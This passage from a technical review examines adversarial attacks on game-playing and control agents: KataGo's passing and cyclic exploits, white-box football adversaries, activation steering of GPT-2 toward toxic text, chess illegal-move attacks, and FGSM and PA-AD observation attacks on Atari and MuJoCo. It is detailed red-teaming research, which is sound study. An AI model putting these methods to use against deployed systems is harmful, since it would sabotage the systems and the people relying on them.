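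Suppose the adversary can set a trap that wins the game if the victim ignores it but loses badly if the victim responds. Ordinary search would reject the trap because it concentrates on the opponent's best reply. But if the victim's network gives a 95% probability to moves that ignore the trap, a search that samples replies from that network will see the trap succeed in about 95% of its simulations and choose it.

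The attack needs query access to simulate the victim's replies. The adversary uses 600 visits per move, and for every simulated reply it has to query the victim's network in a position that may never occur in the real game. The attack doesn't use the victim's value estimate.

The sampling version of the attack perfectly predicts a victim that plays without search, except that KataGo averages its move probabilities over rotated and reflected copies of the board. Another version, A-MCTS-S++, also does this averaging, which makes simulating the victim take up to eight times as much compute, but it performed no better.

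If the victim searches, the sampling version underestimates its strength. The recursive version, A-MCTS-R, fixes this by running the victim's whole search at each simulated reply. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, this adds about 2.5 million visits per move, so Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries with the sampling version.

### The passing exploit

The first attack exploited the way Go games end. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. Human players then agree on which stones are "dead", meaning their owner couldn't save them, and remove them before counting. Computer Go usually skips this step. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules that Wang and colleagues used, an enemy stone inside a player's area can stop that area from counting, unless the player has captured the stone or made the area completely secure.

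The adversary takes one corner of the board and scatters weak stones over the rest. KataGo could capture most of these stones, but it passes before doing so. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The adversary scores its corner, which has no KataGo stones in it, but KataGo gets no points for a much larger area because the adversary's stones are still there.

The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. Training the adversary took about 92,000 games and 20.4 days on one V100, a data-centre GPU. That is 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

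In a sample of 250 games, KataGo won only three, although its value estimate after its last move was always above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points one move before losing by 86.

Some people objected that KataGo was passing as a polite human would in a game it had clearly won. Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned off KataGo's optional features for human-style play. They also used rules KataGo had trained on, although Wu estimated that between a few percent and a fifth of its training used these rules, depending on which small differences in the rules count.

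A bigger problem with the 99.9% figure is how weak KataGo is here without search. Wang and colleagues also tried a simple script that plays random moves as close to the edge of the board as it can. It won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, helped by the bonus points that White receives for moving second. The script needs no access to KataGo, although they got the idea from watching their trained adversary. None of their scripts worked well once KataGo used at least four visits.

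Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when its remaining legal moves all lay inside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. According to the project's web page, *Pass attack*, the patch was meant to stop new adversaries from getting stuck on the same trick. The patch changes the program around the network but not the weights, so an attacker needs an editable copy of the program and couldn't patch an opponent running on someone else's server.

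### The cyclic exploit

With passing ruled out, the same training method found a much more serious weakness. In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling them all.

The adversary first places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. The ring now has enemy stones on both sides and is running out of liberties, but KataGo keeps playing elsewhere until the ring can't be saved. The adversary then captures the ring, which is often large enough to decide the game.

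In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, the adversary started the inner group at move 20 and began to surround the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with one straightforward move, which they suggest even someone who had played for only a few months might have found. In games like this, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until just before the capture.

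Wu suspects that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone without detecting when that information has gone all the way around a ring. It would then count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the ring as very safe. Such rings are rare in normal games, so KataGo has little chance to correct this error through self-play.

In the results below, the adversary played against the same KataGo network without the patch, using 600 visits per move and the sampling version of the search.

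| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this network plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman above about 128 visits. The last figure is rough because it comes from only 50 games, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 84%. KataGo also used 1,024 search threads in those games, which tends to make it a little weaker for the same number of visits. Even so, 10 million visits takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

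The adversary is otherwise a poor Go player. Wang and colleagues ran it for a month on a public Go server, where it ranked at about novice level. When its attack fails, KataGo ends up with most of the board. In the sample games on the project's page *Cyclic attack*, the adversary usually wins by more than 100 points, and when it loses, the margin is also more than 100.

The gradual increase in KataGo's search seems to have been important. The adversary relied mostly on rings after about 270 million training steps, but it struggled against KataGo at 4,096 visits until nearly 500 million. Its early traps closed within a move or two, so even moderate search could detect them. Later it learned to set traps that took more moves to close. KataGo's decisive mistake came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in games at about 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves before it in games at 10 million visits.

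More search may not fix this. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits and gave it 1 billion visits to find the right move. It chose a losing move in all five.

### What the cyclic attack cost

Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or at most 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues could only establish a minimum for KataGo's own training, so the true share may be lower. After 750 GPU-days, the adversary was already winning 65% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits, and after 1,206 it was winning 94%.

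The attack took about 1 million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo trained on. That is much smaller than its share of KataGo's training compute because, in the attack's later stages, KataGo was running thousands of visits for each of its moves. Much of the attacker's compute therefore went to running the victim. Having the weights wouldn't reduce that unless they let the attacker replace the searching victim with something that needs less compute.

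A million games is also far more than a hosted opponent would normally play. The adversary's account on the Go server played about 2,300 games in a month. At that rate, the training games for the passing attack would take more than three years, and those for the cyclic attack more than 36. A local copy that they could play without limit may therefore have helped these attackers more than anything they could have read from the weights.

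### What a more accurate model of the victim is worth

Wang and colleagues' two search methods allow a fairly clean test of how much it helps to predict the victim accurately. The passing adversary had trained only against victims without search. Using 200 visits per move, the adversary won all 160 games against such a victim, but only 15% of games when KataGo used 8 visits. The same adversary won 88% when it simulated that victim exactly.

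The extra computation alone doesn't explain this, because giving the sampling version more visits didn't raise its win rate. Even with exact simulation, the adversary won only 8% of games against a victim using 16 visits, and it couldn't beat one using 32 or more.

An early version of the cyclic adversary, trained against a victim using at most 256 visits, won every test game with exact simulation and fewer without it. The final version gained nothing from exact simulation when the victim used up to 128 visits, but it was already winning nearly every game in that range and had almost no room to improve.

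That high win rate probably comes from the training games. The adversary's search assumes that KataGo doesn't look ahead, but KataGo did look ahead in those games, so the adversary's network learned which traps work on an opponent that searches. The passing adversary never trained against a KataGo that searched, which may be why exact simulation helped it so much.

The cyclic adversary's inaccurate model of KataGo still causes mistakes in games it loses. In four of ten losses against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the adversary had a chance to capture the ring but let KataGo save it. Sometimes its search predicted that KataGo wouldn't defend, so the capture didn't seem urgent. When it simulated KataGo exactly, it found the right move.

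The adversary has more room to improve against victims with very high search budgets, but fully simulating their search takes too much compute. Wang and colleagues therefore looked at simulating only part of it. The adversary lost nine of 50 games against a victim using 1 million visits, and in five of those losses it had thrown away a winning position. The researchers replayed the five mistaken decisions with different amounts of simulated search. Ten simulated visits corrected two of them, 100 corrected three, and 100,000 corrected all five.

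At best, if the adversary had won all five games, its score would have risen from 82% to 92%, but finding one correct move doesn't guarantee a win. Simulating 100 visits adds about 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves, which is few compared with the victim's million. In a separate test of a weaker adversary against a victim using 8,192 visits, more simulated search also tended to help, but the results were noisy because there were only 48 games at each setting.

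All of this requires only query access, and reading the weights wouldn't make an exact simulation any more accurate.

### An attack on an AlphaZero replica

Timbers and colleagues used a very similar method against a different program, DeepMind's replica of AlphaZero. Their search also took the victim's replies from the victim's policy network alone, even though the real victim used search. Wang and colleagues report that the attack won 90% of games against the replica without search and 65% when the replica searched with 800 visits.

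The difference between 65% and 97% doesn't by itself show that this attack is weaker, because the programs were different and nobody outside DeepMind could play the replica to see how strong it was. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength at 800 visits in three ways. The lowest estimate put it among the top 300 human players, and the highest made it slightly superhuman.

Timbers and colleagues also increased the victim's search gradually, but they didn't start with older, weaker versions of the network. Their 90% result suggests that an attacker doesn't need a published training history, at least against a victim that doesn't search.

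They also tested their method on games where the true exploitability is known, which neither Go attack could do. Against a player that moves at random, their neural network attacker achieved 94% of the maximum possible gain in Liar's Dice, a small bluffing game, and 86% in Leduc poker. In a much larger poker game with restricted bet sizes, it achieved 99% against a random player but only 69% against one that always calls.

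In the last result, the victim always called, and the attacker could query it during its search. The attacker still missed almost a third of the possible gain, while an older method with a built-in poker heuristic got 99% of it. The problem was in the attacker's learning, because further access to such a simple policy would have revealed nothing new.

### The missing comparison with the weights

Neither Go attack has a matching run in which the attacker used the victim's weights. In the closest experiment, Wang and colleagues started their adversary from an early KataGo network instead of random weights and trained it against the patched KataGo.

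This adversary found another weakness, in positions called seki. In a seki, both sides have stones at risk and whoever plays there first loses theirs, so the right move is often to pass. The patch didn't allow KataGo to pass, so it played and lost its stones. The unpatched KataGo passed and beat the adversary.

The run that started from a competent Go player exposed a flaw in the patch, while the run that started from random weights exposed a flaw in KataGo itself. This fits Wang and colleagues' argument for starting from random weights, but two runs are too few to confirm it. The competent starting network wasn't the victim; it came from early in KataGo's training and had the same 6-block design as the adversary's usual network. An attacker who wanted to start from the victim's own weights would need a 40-block network, which takes about 48 times as much compute to evaluate as the 6-block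 one.

Wang and colleagues also propose an attack, A-MCTS-VM, that would use the victim's weights directly, but they report no results for it. The attacker would copy the victim's network and train the copy further to predict the moves that the victim plays after searching. The adversary could then use these predictions in its own search. They should be more accurate than the victim's unsearched policy and take no more compute to obtain. The attack could therefore take less compute than one that simulates the victim's search.

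Even this attack doesn't need the weights, because the attacker could train the predictor from scratch. Wang and colleagues expect that to take more data in Go than the tens of millions of timesteps Bui and colleagues needed to imitate victims in continuous control tasks. An attacker with query access might need less data if they first trained the predictor on the victim's full move probabilities, which contain more information than single moves.

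Measuring how much access to the weights helps an attacker in Go would require running the cyclic attack with and without that access, using equal compute. Final win rates would be a poor measure because they are already close to 100% at 4,096 visits. It would be better to compare how much training each attacker needs to reach a given win rate. Wang and colleagues' adversary, for example, took 750 GPU-days to reach 65%.

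## What does seeing the victim's internal activations add?

In simulated football, Casper and colleagues compared adversaries that could read the victim's internal activations with adversaries that saw only the pitch, a comparison that is missing in Go. The best adversary with access to the activations needed about a tenth as much training as the pitch-only adversaries to reach the same score. It is less clear that knowing about the victim helped, because the activations may simply have saved the adversary from learning to interpret the pitch itself.

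### How the football adversary works

The experiment first appeared in *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman, 2022), an earlier version of *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*. It uses Google Research Football, where each agent controls a team of 11 players. Both agents see the same four most recent frames, which show the positions of the two teams, the ball and the active player, and then choose their actions at the same time. An agent gains 1 point for scoring a goal, loses 1 point for conceding one, and gains 0.1 for moving the ball forward by a tenth of the pitch.

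Each step of the adversary's training works like this:

1. The victim's network processes the frames, computes its action probabilities and a value estimate, and draws an action.
2. The adversary receives the frames and a list of numbers, $m_t$, from the victim's computation.
3. The adversary's network processes the frames through its own image layers. It takes in $m_t$ at the first fully connected layer after these and again at the last, so that it can learn both complicated and simple uses for the numbers.
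4. The game carries out both actions, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the adversary's weights using the reward.

Schott and colleagues say that using a trained adversary of this kind takes one forward and one backward pass, but the method does not require the backward pass.

The victim's value estimate can help because PPO trains a value estimate for the adversary alongside its policy. PPO judges each action by how much better things went than this estimate predicted. In the simplest form, the difference is

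$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V_{\text{adv}}(s_{t+1}) - V_{\text{adv}}(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the adversary's reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. If $A_t$ is positive, PPO makes the action more probable. At the start of training, $V_{\text{adv}}$ is meaningless, so the adversary learns little from a step that brings no reward. But one team's gain is roughly the other's loss, so $V_{\text{adv}}(s) \approx -V_{\text{vict}}(s)$.

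Suppose the adversary moves a defender out of position. Nobody scores, but the victim's value estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Reversing the sign gives the adversary a value estimate that falls from −0.3 to −0.5, so $A_t$ is about −0.2 if $\gamma$ is close to 1. The adversary can therefore learn from the mistake without conceding a goal. To use the victim's estimate this way, the adversary's last layer only has to learn a weight of about −1 on that one input.

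The victim's estimate can be badly wrong, as KataGo's was in the cyclic attack. An adversary can learn to correct for the error because $m_t$ is only one of its inputs, but learning to do so also takes training.

### A tenth of the training

Casper and colleagues trained 20 victims for 50 million timesteps each. In the first half of training, the victims played a rule-based bot and received a bonus for varying their actions. In the second half, they played an agent from the first half and received a penalty for varying their actions, which made them more predictable.

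Four kinds of adversary then trained against these victims, also for 50 million timesteps and starting from random weights. For each kind, the table gives a p value, which is the probability of a lead over the black-box control at least as large as the one observed if the extra information made no difference.

| Adversary | What it receives besides the frames | p value against the control |
|---|---|---|
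| Black-box control | Nothing | – |
| Action and value | The victim's action probabilities and value estimate | 0.00638 |
| Latent | The activations of the victim's final layer | 0.00001 |
| Full | All of these | 0.00002 |

The largest p value, multiplied by three to allow for the three tests, is 0.019. All three groups learned faster than the control and finished ahead of it, and the two that received activations did best. Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman add in their February 2023 workshop version that both of these groups did as well after 5 million timesteps as the control did after 50 million.

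It is harder to say how much better they were at the end, because Casper and colleagues plot the scores as learning curves without stating the final averages. The axis marks run from −8 to 2 net points per game, so none of the groups can have finished far ahead of their victims.

Unlike the cyclic adversary in Go, the football control left plenty of room for improvement, even though it trained for as long as its victims. Extra information could therefore make a visible difference in football.

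Every group trained for the same number of timesteps, so extra games can't explain the white-box adversaries' lead. Reading $m_t$ also adds almost no computation during training, because the victim's network has to run anyway to choose its action.

### Did the activations add anything beyond the outputs?

An attacker with query access could get everything the action-and-value adversary received, so this adversary's lead over the control measures what some query access adds to play-only access. Only the latent and full groups received more information than that.

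To measure what seeing the victim's internal activations adds, we need to compare the latent group with the action-and-value group. Casper and colleagues tested each group only against the control, so the latent group's smaller p value doesn't show how reliably it beat the action-and-value group.

The p values allow a rough comparison of the groups. A t test divides the difference between two averages by the standard error of that difference. With 20 adversaries in each group, the p values correspond to a lead over the control of about 2.6 standard errors for action and value, and about 4.9 for latents. If the standard errors were equal, the latent group's lead was almost twice as large, and it would have beaten the action-and-value group by about 2.3 standard errors, for a two-sided p value of around 0.03. The same calculation for the full group gives a p value of about 0.05.

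The activations probably helped beyond what the outputs provided, but the evidence is much weaker than a p value of 0.00001 suggests. The estimate assumes an ordinary unpaired test and similar variation in every group, and the individual scores would be enough to check it.

The action-and-value group also made limited use of queries. It received the victim's outputs only for the current position on the pitch, whereas Wang and colleagues' Go adversary also queried positions that might arise later. A football adversary that looked ahead like this would need a simulator and much more computation. It might have closed the gap with the latent group, but nobody has run that comparison.

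### A head start on reading the pitch

The victim computes its action probabilities and value estimate from its final layer, so the latent adversary could learn to reconstruct both. That may be why the full group, which also received them directly, did no better than the latent adversary. Any further benefit from the activations must have come from other information in that layer.

One likely benefit of seeing the victim's activations is that they provide a useful summary of the pitch. The victim spent 50 million timesteps learning to turn the 110,592 numbers in each observation into a few features that matter for playing football. An adversary that starts with random weights would otherwise have to learn these features from scratch.

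If this explains the result, the features might not need to come from the victim. Another well-trained football network could provide a similar summary, and an attacker could train one without access to the victim. Casper and colleagues had 20 victims, so they could have tested this by giving an adversary the activations of a different victim from the one it was playing. If the adversary learned just as fast, access to its own victim's activations would have added little.

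Another useful control would be a black-box adversary that starts from a network already trained to play football. The experiment includes neither control, so it can't separate the effect of knowing this particular victim from the effect of understanding the game better in general.

It is also unclear how much the adversaries exploited their victims' particular weaknesses. Casper and colleagues count any policy that makes the victim fail as adversarial, even if it would do equally well against other opponents. The white-box adversaries may simply have learned to play good football sooner. One could check this by testing them against a new opponent while the original victim's network still supplies the activations. An adversary that relied on its victim's weaknesses should do much worse.

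### Reading a move before it happens

The white-box adversaries also had a timing advantage. Both teams act at once, but these adversaries receive the victim's action probabilities, or the activations that determine them, before choosing their own actions. Casper and colleagues included the probabilities to give the adversary "a glimpse of the near future".

Suppose the victim has the ball and is 95% likely to pass to the left. The adversary can see this and start moving a defender to intercept the pass in the same step. The control would need many games to learn to predict the pass from the frames alone. The penalty for varied actions probably made this information more valuable, because a predictable victim's probabilities nearly reveal its action.

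To use this advantage in a real match, the attacker has to run the victim's network while playing. Someone who has stolen the weights can do that if they receive the same frames as the victim and their computer is fast enough. If they had the weights only during training, their finished adversary would be missing some of its inputs. An update to the victim could also cause problems, because the old copy's activations would no longer match the way the victim plays. Gleave and colleagues' adversaries don't need to run the victim's network after training.

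Go players take turns, so the attacker has no simultaneous move to read, and Wang and colleagues' search already predicts the victim's replies with query access. The part of the football advantage that comes from timing is therefore no reason to expect the weights to help in Go.

### Smaller effects outside football

In the revised version, Casper and colleagues also tried the method on the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The adversary received an encoding of the start of a text and chose 768 numbers to alter the activations in GPT-2's fourth layer. GPT-2 then continued the text for 15 tokens, or pieces of words. A separate classifier scored how toxic the result was, and that score determined the adversary's reward.

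White-box adversaries also received activations from the victim's fourth layer as input. Nine white-box adversaries and nine controls trained for 150,000 timesteps. The white-box group was ahead at 90,000 timesteps (p = 0.00193), but the two groups performed similarly by the end. If Casper and colleagues chose to test at 90,000 timesteps after seeing the curves, the p value overstates the evidence.

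The control in this experiment is also odd, because both groups changed numbers inside GPT-2, which a black-box attacker can't do. The experiment therefore measures how much reading the activations helps an attacker who can already alter them.

In another set of experiments, Casper and colleagues tested whether white-box adversaries are better to train against. The learner was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. One of three adversaries interfered with its actions in each training episode. They then removed the adversaries and tested the runner under 64 combinations of altered mass and friction.

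In the 2022 version, runners trained with white-box adversaries earned an average reward of 1,019, compared with 914 for those trained with black-box adversaries (p = 0.111) and 902 for those trained with no adversary. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, agents averaged 716 with white-box training and 645 with black-box training (p = 0.009). Casper and colleagues concluded that white-box training probably made the agents more robust.

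For the revised version, they repeated the HalfCheetah experiment with a different learning algorithm and slightly more runners. They found no sign of a difference between white-box and black-box adversaries, and withdrew the claim that white-box access helped. White-box training still beat training without an adversary (p = 0.036), but so did ordinary adversarial training in their replication of earlier work.

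These weaker results fit the idea that the football activations mainly helped the adversary learn to interpret the pitch sooner. HalfCheetah's observation is already a list of positions of its body, so an adversary has much less to learn about interpreting it. The GPT-2 controls also received an encoding instead of having to learn from raw text. But the HalfCheetah victim kept learning while its adversaries trained, so the meaning of its activations may have kept changing, which could also explain why they didn't help.

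### Has anyone confirmed the result?

The football experiment doesn't appear to have a published replication. A student project on two-player Pong, *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Self-Play* by PavelCz, provides an informal negative result. Its readme lists "unsuccessful white-box adversarial policies" among the code, but doesn't describe what the policies received from the victim or how badly they did. The group's name suggests a course in the winter of 2020, so the project probably came before the football experiment.

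Casper mentioned another weak result in a note that the organisation Effective Thesis published in October 2022. Instead of the victim's real internal information, he gave the adversary a model of the victim learned from black-box access, and the results "were not strong".

Some later work on adversarial policies has aimed to use less access to the victim. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) assumes a black-box victim whose training reward is also secret, so the attacker learns only from whether the victim succeeds at its task. Jiang and colleagues likewise present it as an advantage that their attack doesn't need the victim's internals. Neither paper tested whether seeing the victim's activations would have improved its attack.

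Casper and colleagues argue from their results that outside auditors may need white-box access to evaluate a system thoroughly. The football results support this best for an auditor who can play only a limited number of games. Those results don't include an example of a weakness that white-box adversaries found and black-box ones missed.

### Move probabilities against a board probe in chess

A more recent chess experiment used activations differently. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) attacked 24 networks with GPT-2's design. Each network had learned to play by predicting the next move from the list of moves so far. It never received the board position as input, so it had to infer from the list which moves were legal. The attacker played White using only legal moves and won if the network replied with an illegal one.

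On each turn, the attackers scored every legal move and played the highest-scoring one, without learning from experience. One attack scored each move by the highest probability that the network would then give to any illegal reply. An attacker could do this with query access.

In another attack, Balogh and Jelasity trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict which piece is on each of the 64 squares from the activations in the network's last layer. The attacker then chose the move after which the predicted board differed most from the real one. They hoped the network would make illegal moves if it represented the board incorrectly.

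Each attack played 1,000 games against each network, starting from different openings. The table shows how often the attacks made networks trained in the standard way, to predict the next move, play an illegal move. The last column shows results for an attacker that picked legal moves at random.

| Games the network trained on | Move probabilities | Board probe | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random games | 99.6% | 88.6% | 95.4% |
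| 2 million random games | 99.9% | 77.9% | 85.4% |
| 10 million random games | 97.2% | 54.1% | 67.3% |
| 16 million human games | about 39% | about 6% | 10.7% |

The attack that used move probabilities was the strongest against all 24 networks. The probe attack did worse than random moves against all 12 networks trained on random games. The network trained on human games looks much safer, but it was less reliable in unfamiliar positions. When games began with 60 random legal moves, the move-probability attack succeeded 86% of the time and the probe attack 25%.

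The probe attack failed because the network's choice of move had little to do with the board that the probe read. Balogh and Jelasity checked whether the illegal moves the attack forced would have been legal on the probe's board. For networks trained on the largest datasets, only 2% to 19% would have been, so a mistaken board of the kind the probe read couldn't explain most of the illegal moves.

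Activations may still be useful to an attacker despite this result, because the probe reduced them to a guess about the board, while the stronger attack aimed directly at illegal moves. Anyone who can read the last layer of a downloaded network can also read its outputs, so they can use the stronger attack too.

How an attack used the same outputs also made a big difference. A third attack always played the legal move that the network gave the lowest probability, to try to reach unfamiliar positions. Against the standard network trained on 10 million random games, it forced an illegal move in 52% of games, compared with 97% for the attack that looked for illegal replies.

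In football, the adversary learned what to use from the activations, whereas in chess the researchers decided in advance that the board mattered. A better test in chess would train two adversaries for the same number of games, giving one only the network's move probabilities and the other both the probabilities and the activations.

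## What do gradients add when the attacker can alter the victim's observations?

In Atari games, the victim sees tens of thousands of pixel values, and an attacker who can alter them does far more damage with the victim's gradients than by trial and error. The difference is much smaller for simulated robots that observe only 11 or 17 numbers. On one of these robots, the attacker without gradients did more damage.

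### One gradient for each frame

The best attack on the one-layer toy victim shifted every input by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which researchers first used on image classifiers, applies the same rule to a deep network by treating it as linear around the current input. Let $x$ be the observation, $\pi(a \mid x)$ the victim's probability for action $a$, and $a^*$ the action it currently favours. The attacker defines a loss that grows as $a^*$ becomes less likely,

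$$J(x) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid x)$$

and adds to the observation the change

$$\eta = \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x)\big)$$

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tried this on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Their victims observed the last four frames in greyscale, or 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. They trained some victims with TRPO or A3C, which learn action probabilities, and others with DQN, which learns a value for each action and always takes the highest-valued one.

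A DQN victim's choice of action provides no useful gradient, because a tiny change to the frame almost never changes which action has the highest value. Huang and colleagues instead computed the attack by converting the action values into probabilities, which they could do because they had the network. An attacker who sees only the chosen action would notice nothing until the change to the frame was large enough to change the action.

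With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the attack in many cases cut the victim's score by at least half. DQN victims were the most vulnerable. But an ordinary 8-bit image stores 256 levels of grey, about 0.004 apart, so saving the altered frame as an image would erase a change of 0.001. The attacker has to insert the change after the victim's software has converted the screen to decimal numbers, and anyone who can do that could probably change the victim's action directly. The result is better evidence of how sensitive these networks are than of a practical way to beat them.

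Huang and colleagues also tried concentrating the same total change on a few inputs. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the total is about 28, enough to turn 28 black pixel values white. For a given $\varepsilon$, this attack did the most damage, and its changes are large enough to survive rounding. In one Pong example, the attack added a fake ball below the real one.

They then tested two attackers without access to the victim's weights. The first knew the training algorithm and network design, and computed the changes to the observations on another network trained in the same way from a different random start. The second didn't know the algorithm and used a network trained with a different one. Attacks that used the victim's own gradients lowered scores the most, followed by the first attacker's and then the second's. The second attacker still lowered scores significantly in most games, especially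 with a larger $\varepsilon$.

When the attack changed only a few pixels, gradients from a network trained with a different algorithm worked nearly as well as the victim's own for most combinations of game and algorithm. A likely reason is that any network that has learned Pong will respond to a fake ball as if it were real, whereas faint noise over the whole frame exploits the details of one network. The networks also all had the same design, which probably made the attacks transfer more easily than a real outsider's would.

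### Why the biggest change of action may cost little

FGSM is designed to stop the victim from choosing its top-ranked action in the current frame, without accounting for later consequences. Suppose a robot has 20 steps to walk along a path. It gains 1 point for a step forward, loses 1 for a step back and gets nothing for a step to the side. But if it takes two steps to the left, it falls into a pit, loses 100 points and the game ends.

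FGSM makes a step forward less likely but doesn't control which action replaces it. A more careful attacker might use the victim's estimate of its total reward after each action. At the start, these estimates are 20 for a step forward, 19 for a step to the side and 18 for a step back, so the attacker makes the robot step back. The same thing happens at every later step, and the robot finishes with −20 points, whereas two steps to the left would have given −100.

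The estimates mislead the attacker because they assume that the robot will play normally from the next step onwards, but the attacker will interfere again. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call attacks that plan only one step ahead "myopic" and prove that planning this way can fail to find the strongest attack.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example without a neural network. An agent crosses a grid containing traps to reach a target, following a lookup table that is optimal when nobody interferes. The attacker can make the agent believe it is in a neighbouring cell. The attacker plans these deceptions over many steps and repeatedly makes the agent walk into a trap. A lookup table has no gradient, so this attack depends entirely on planning.

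### Learning the changes by trial and error

Zhang and colleagues turned this into a general attack. The attacker's action is the false observation $\hat{s}$ that it shows the victim. As with an opponent inside the game, a fixed victim becomes part of the attacker's environment:

$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s, \hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

The victim chooses its action based on the altered observation $\hat{s}$, but the game continues from the true state $s$. At each step, the attacker's network reads the true state and outputs a change for every number in the observation. The program clips these changes to at most $\varepsilon$, the victim acts, and the attacker receives the negative of the victim's reward. PPO uses this reward to train the attacker's network.

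The method doesn't need the victim's gradients, or even its action probabilities. The attacker only has to run the victim, feed it altered observations and measure its reward. They can read less than an attacker with full query access, but control more than one with play-only access.

Zhang and colleagues tested the learned attack on four simulated MuJoCo robots against five other attacks, including random noise and several gradient-based methods. The learned attack did the most damage to all four ordinarily trained robots. The best of the others, Robust Sarsa, cut the score of the four-legged Ant from 5,687 to 268 and that of HalfCheetah from 7,117 to 489, which means they almost stopped moving. The learned attack made them run in the wrong direction, which brought their scores down to −872 and −660. On these robots, an attack that planned ahead without gradients did more damage than gradient-based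 attacks that did not plan ahead.

### Learning a direction and leaving the pixels to the gradient

The weakness of this method is the number of things it has to learn. For an Atari victim, the attacker's network must output 28,224 numbers for every frame, and a single reward says very little about which of them helped. Sun and colleagues split the task in two. They call their method Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD), and against a victim that always takes its top action it works like this:

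1. The director, a network that learns by reinforcement learning, looks at the true state and picks the action it wants the victim to take.
2. The actor, an optimisation procedure with nothing to learn, uses the victim's gradients to find the change that best produces this action.
3. The victim acts on the altered observation.
4. The director receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed and updates its choices.

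If the director wants action $\hat{a}$, the actor looks for

$$\tilde{s} = \arg\max_{\|\tilde{s} - s\| \le \varepsilon} \Big( \pi(\hat{a} \mid \tilde{s}) - \max_{a \ne \hat{a}} \pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) \Big)$$

The quantity in brackets is positive when $\hat{a}$ is the victim's top action. If the victim samples its actions from its probabilities, the director instead specifies a direction, meaning how much to raise or lower each action's probability, and the actor shifts the probabilities as far as it can in that direction.

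In Atari, the director therefore searches over at most 18 actions instead of 28,224 pixel values. In the pit example, it would only have to learn to request "left" on both of the first two steps. Sun and colleagues prove that the best director, paired with an actor that solves its problem exactly, is as strong as the best possible attack with the same $\varepsilon$. In practice, the actor solves its problem only approximately.

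PA-AD was compared with Zhang and colleagues' attack, with both trained for the same number of steps. The table gives the average scores of DQN victims. The one-step gradient attack, like Huang and colleagues' FGSM, aims to make the victim's favourite action less likely.

| Game | No attack | Random noise | One-step gradient | Learned without gradients | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 95 | 53 | 94 | 19 |
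| Pong | 21 | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 34 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 1,623 | 1,650 | 819 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 227 | 221 | 30 | 202 | 0 |

The attacker that learned without the victim's gradients did hardly better than random noise. It might have improved with more training, but at equal training gradients made a very large difference. Even the one-step attack beat the gradient-free attacker in every game, the opposite of the result with the robots. Planning still helped in some games, such as RoadRunner and Boxing. In Seaquest it added almost nothing, since a one-step attack with a better optimiser got the score down to 2,337.

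The changes in this table were at most 0.001 per pixel value, and at most 0.0002 in Pong, so rounding the images to 8 bits would erase them too.

For the robots, the comparison comes out differently:

| Robot | Numbers observed | No attack | Learned without gradients | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 17 | 4,472 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | −660 | −356 |
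| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | −872 | −2,580 |

The attacker without gradients removed 76% of Walker's score, and PA-AD removed 82%. On Hopper, they removed 80% and 95%. On HalfCheetah, the attacker without gradients did better. The only large gap is on Ant, where PA-AD removed another 1,708 points, or 30% of the normal score. Sun and colleagues attribute this to Ant's larger observation. That fits the Atari results, but the number of inputs can't be the only factor, because the gap is wider on Hopper than on Walker. The averages come from 50 episodes and don't show how much the results would change if the attackers were retrained.

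Neither method corresponds to full query access. An attacker who could read the victim's output for any input could run PA-AD's actor with estimated gradients. Changing one input at a time, they would need 12 queries per gradient for Hopper, 112 for Ant and 28,225 for an Atari frame. The Hopper and Ant queries would take little compute on a local copy, so for these robots, most of what PA-AD gains from gradients should be available without the weights. For Atari, the attacker would need either many queries or a more efficient way to estimate the gradient.

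### Robots that are harder to fool

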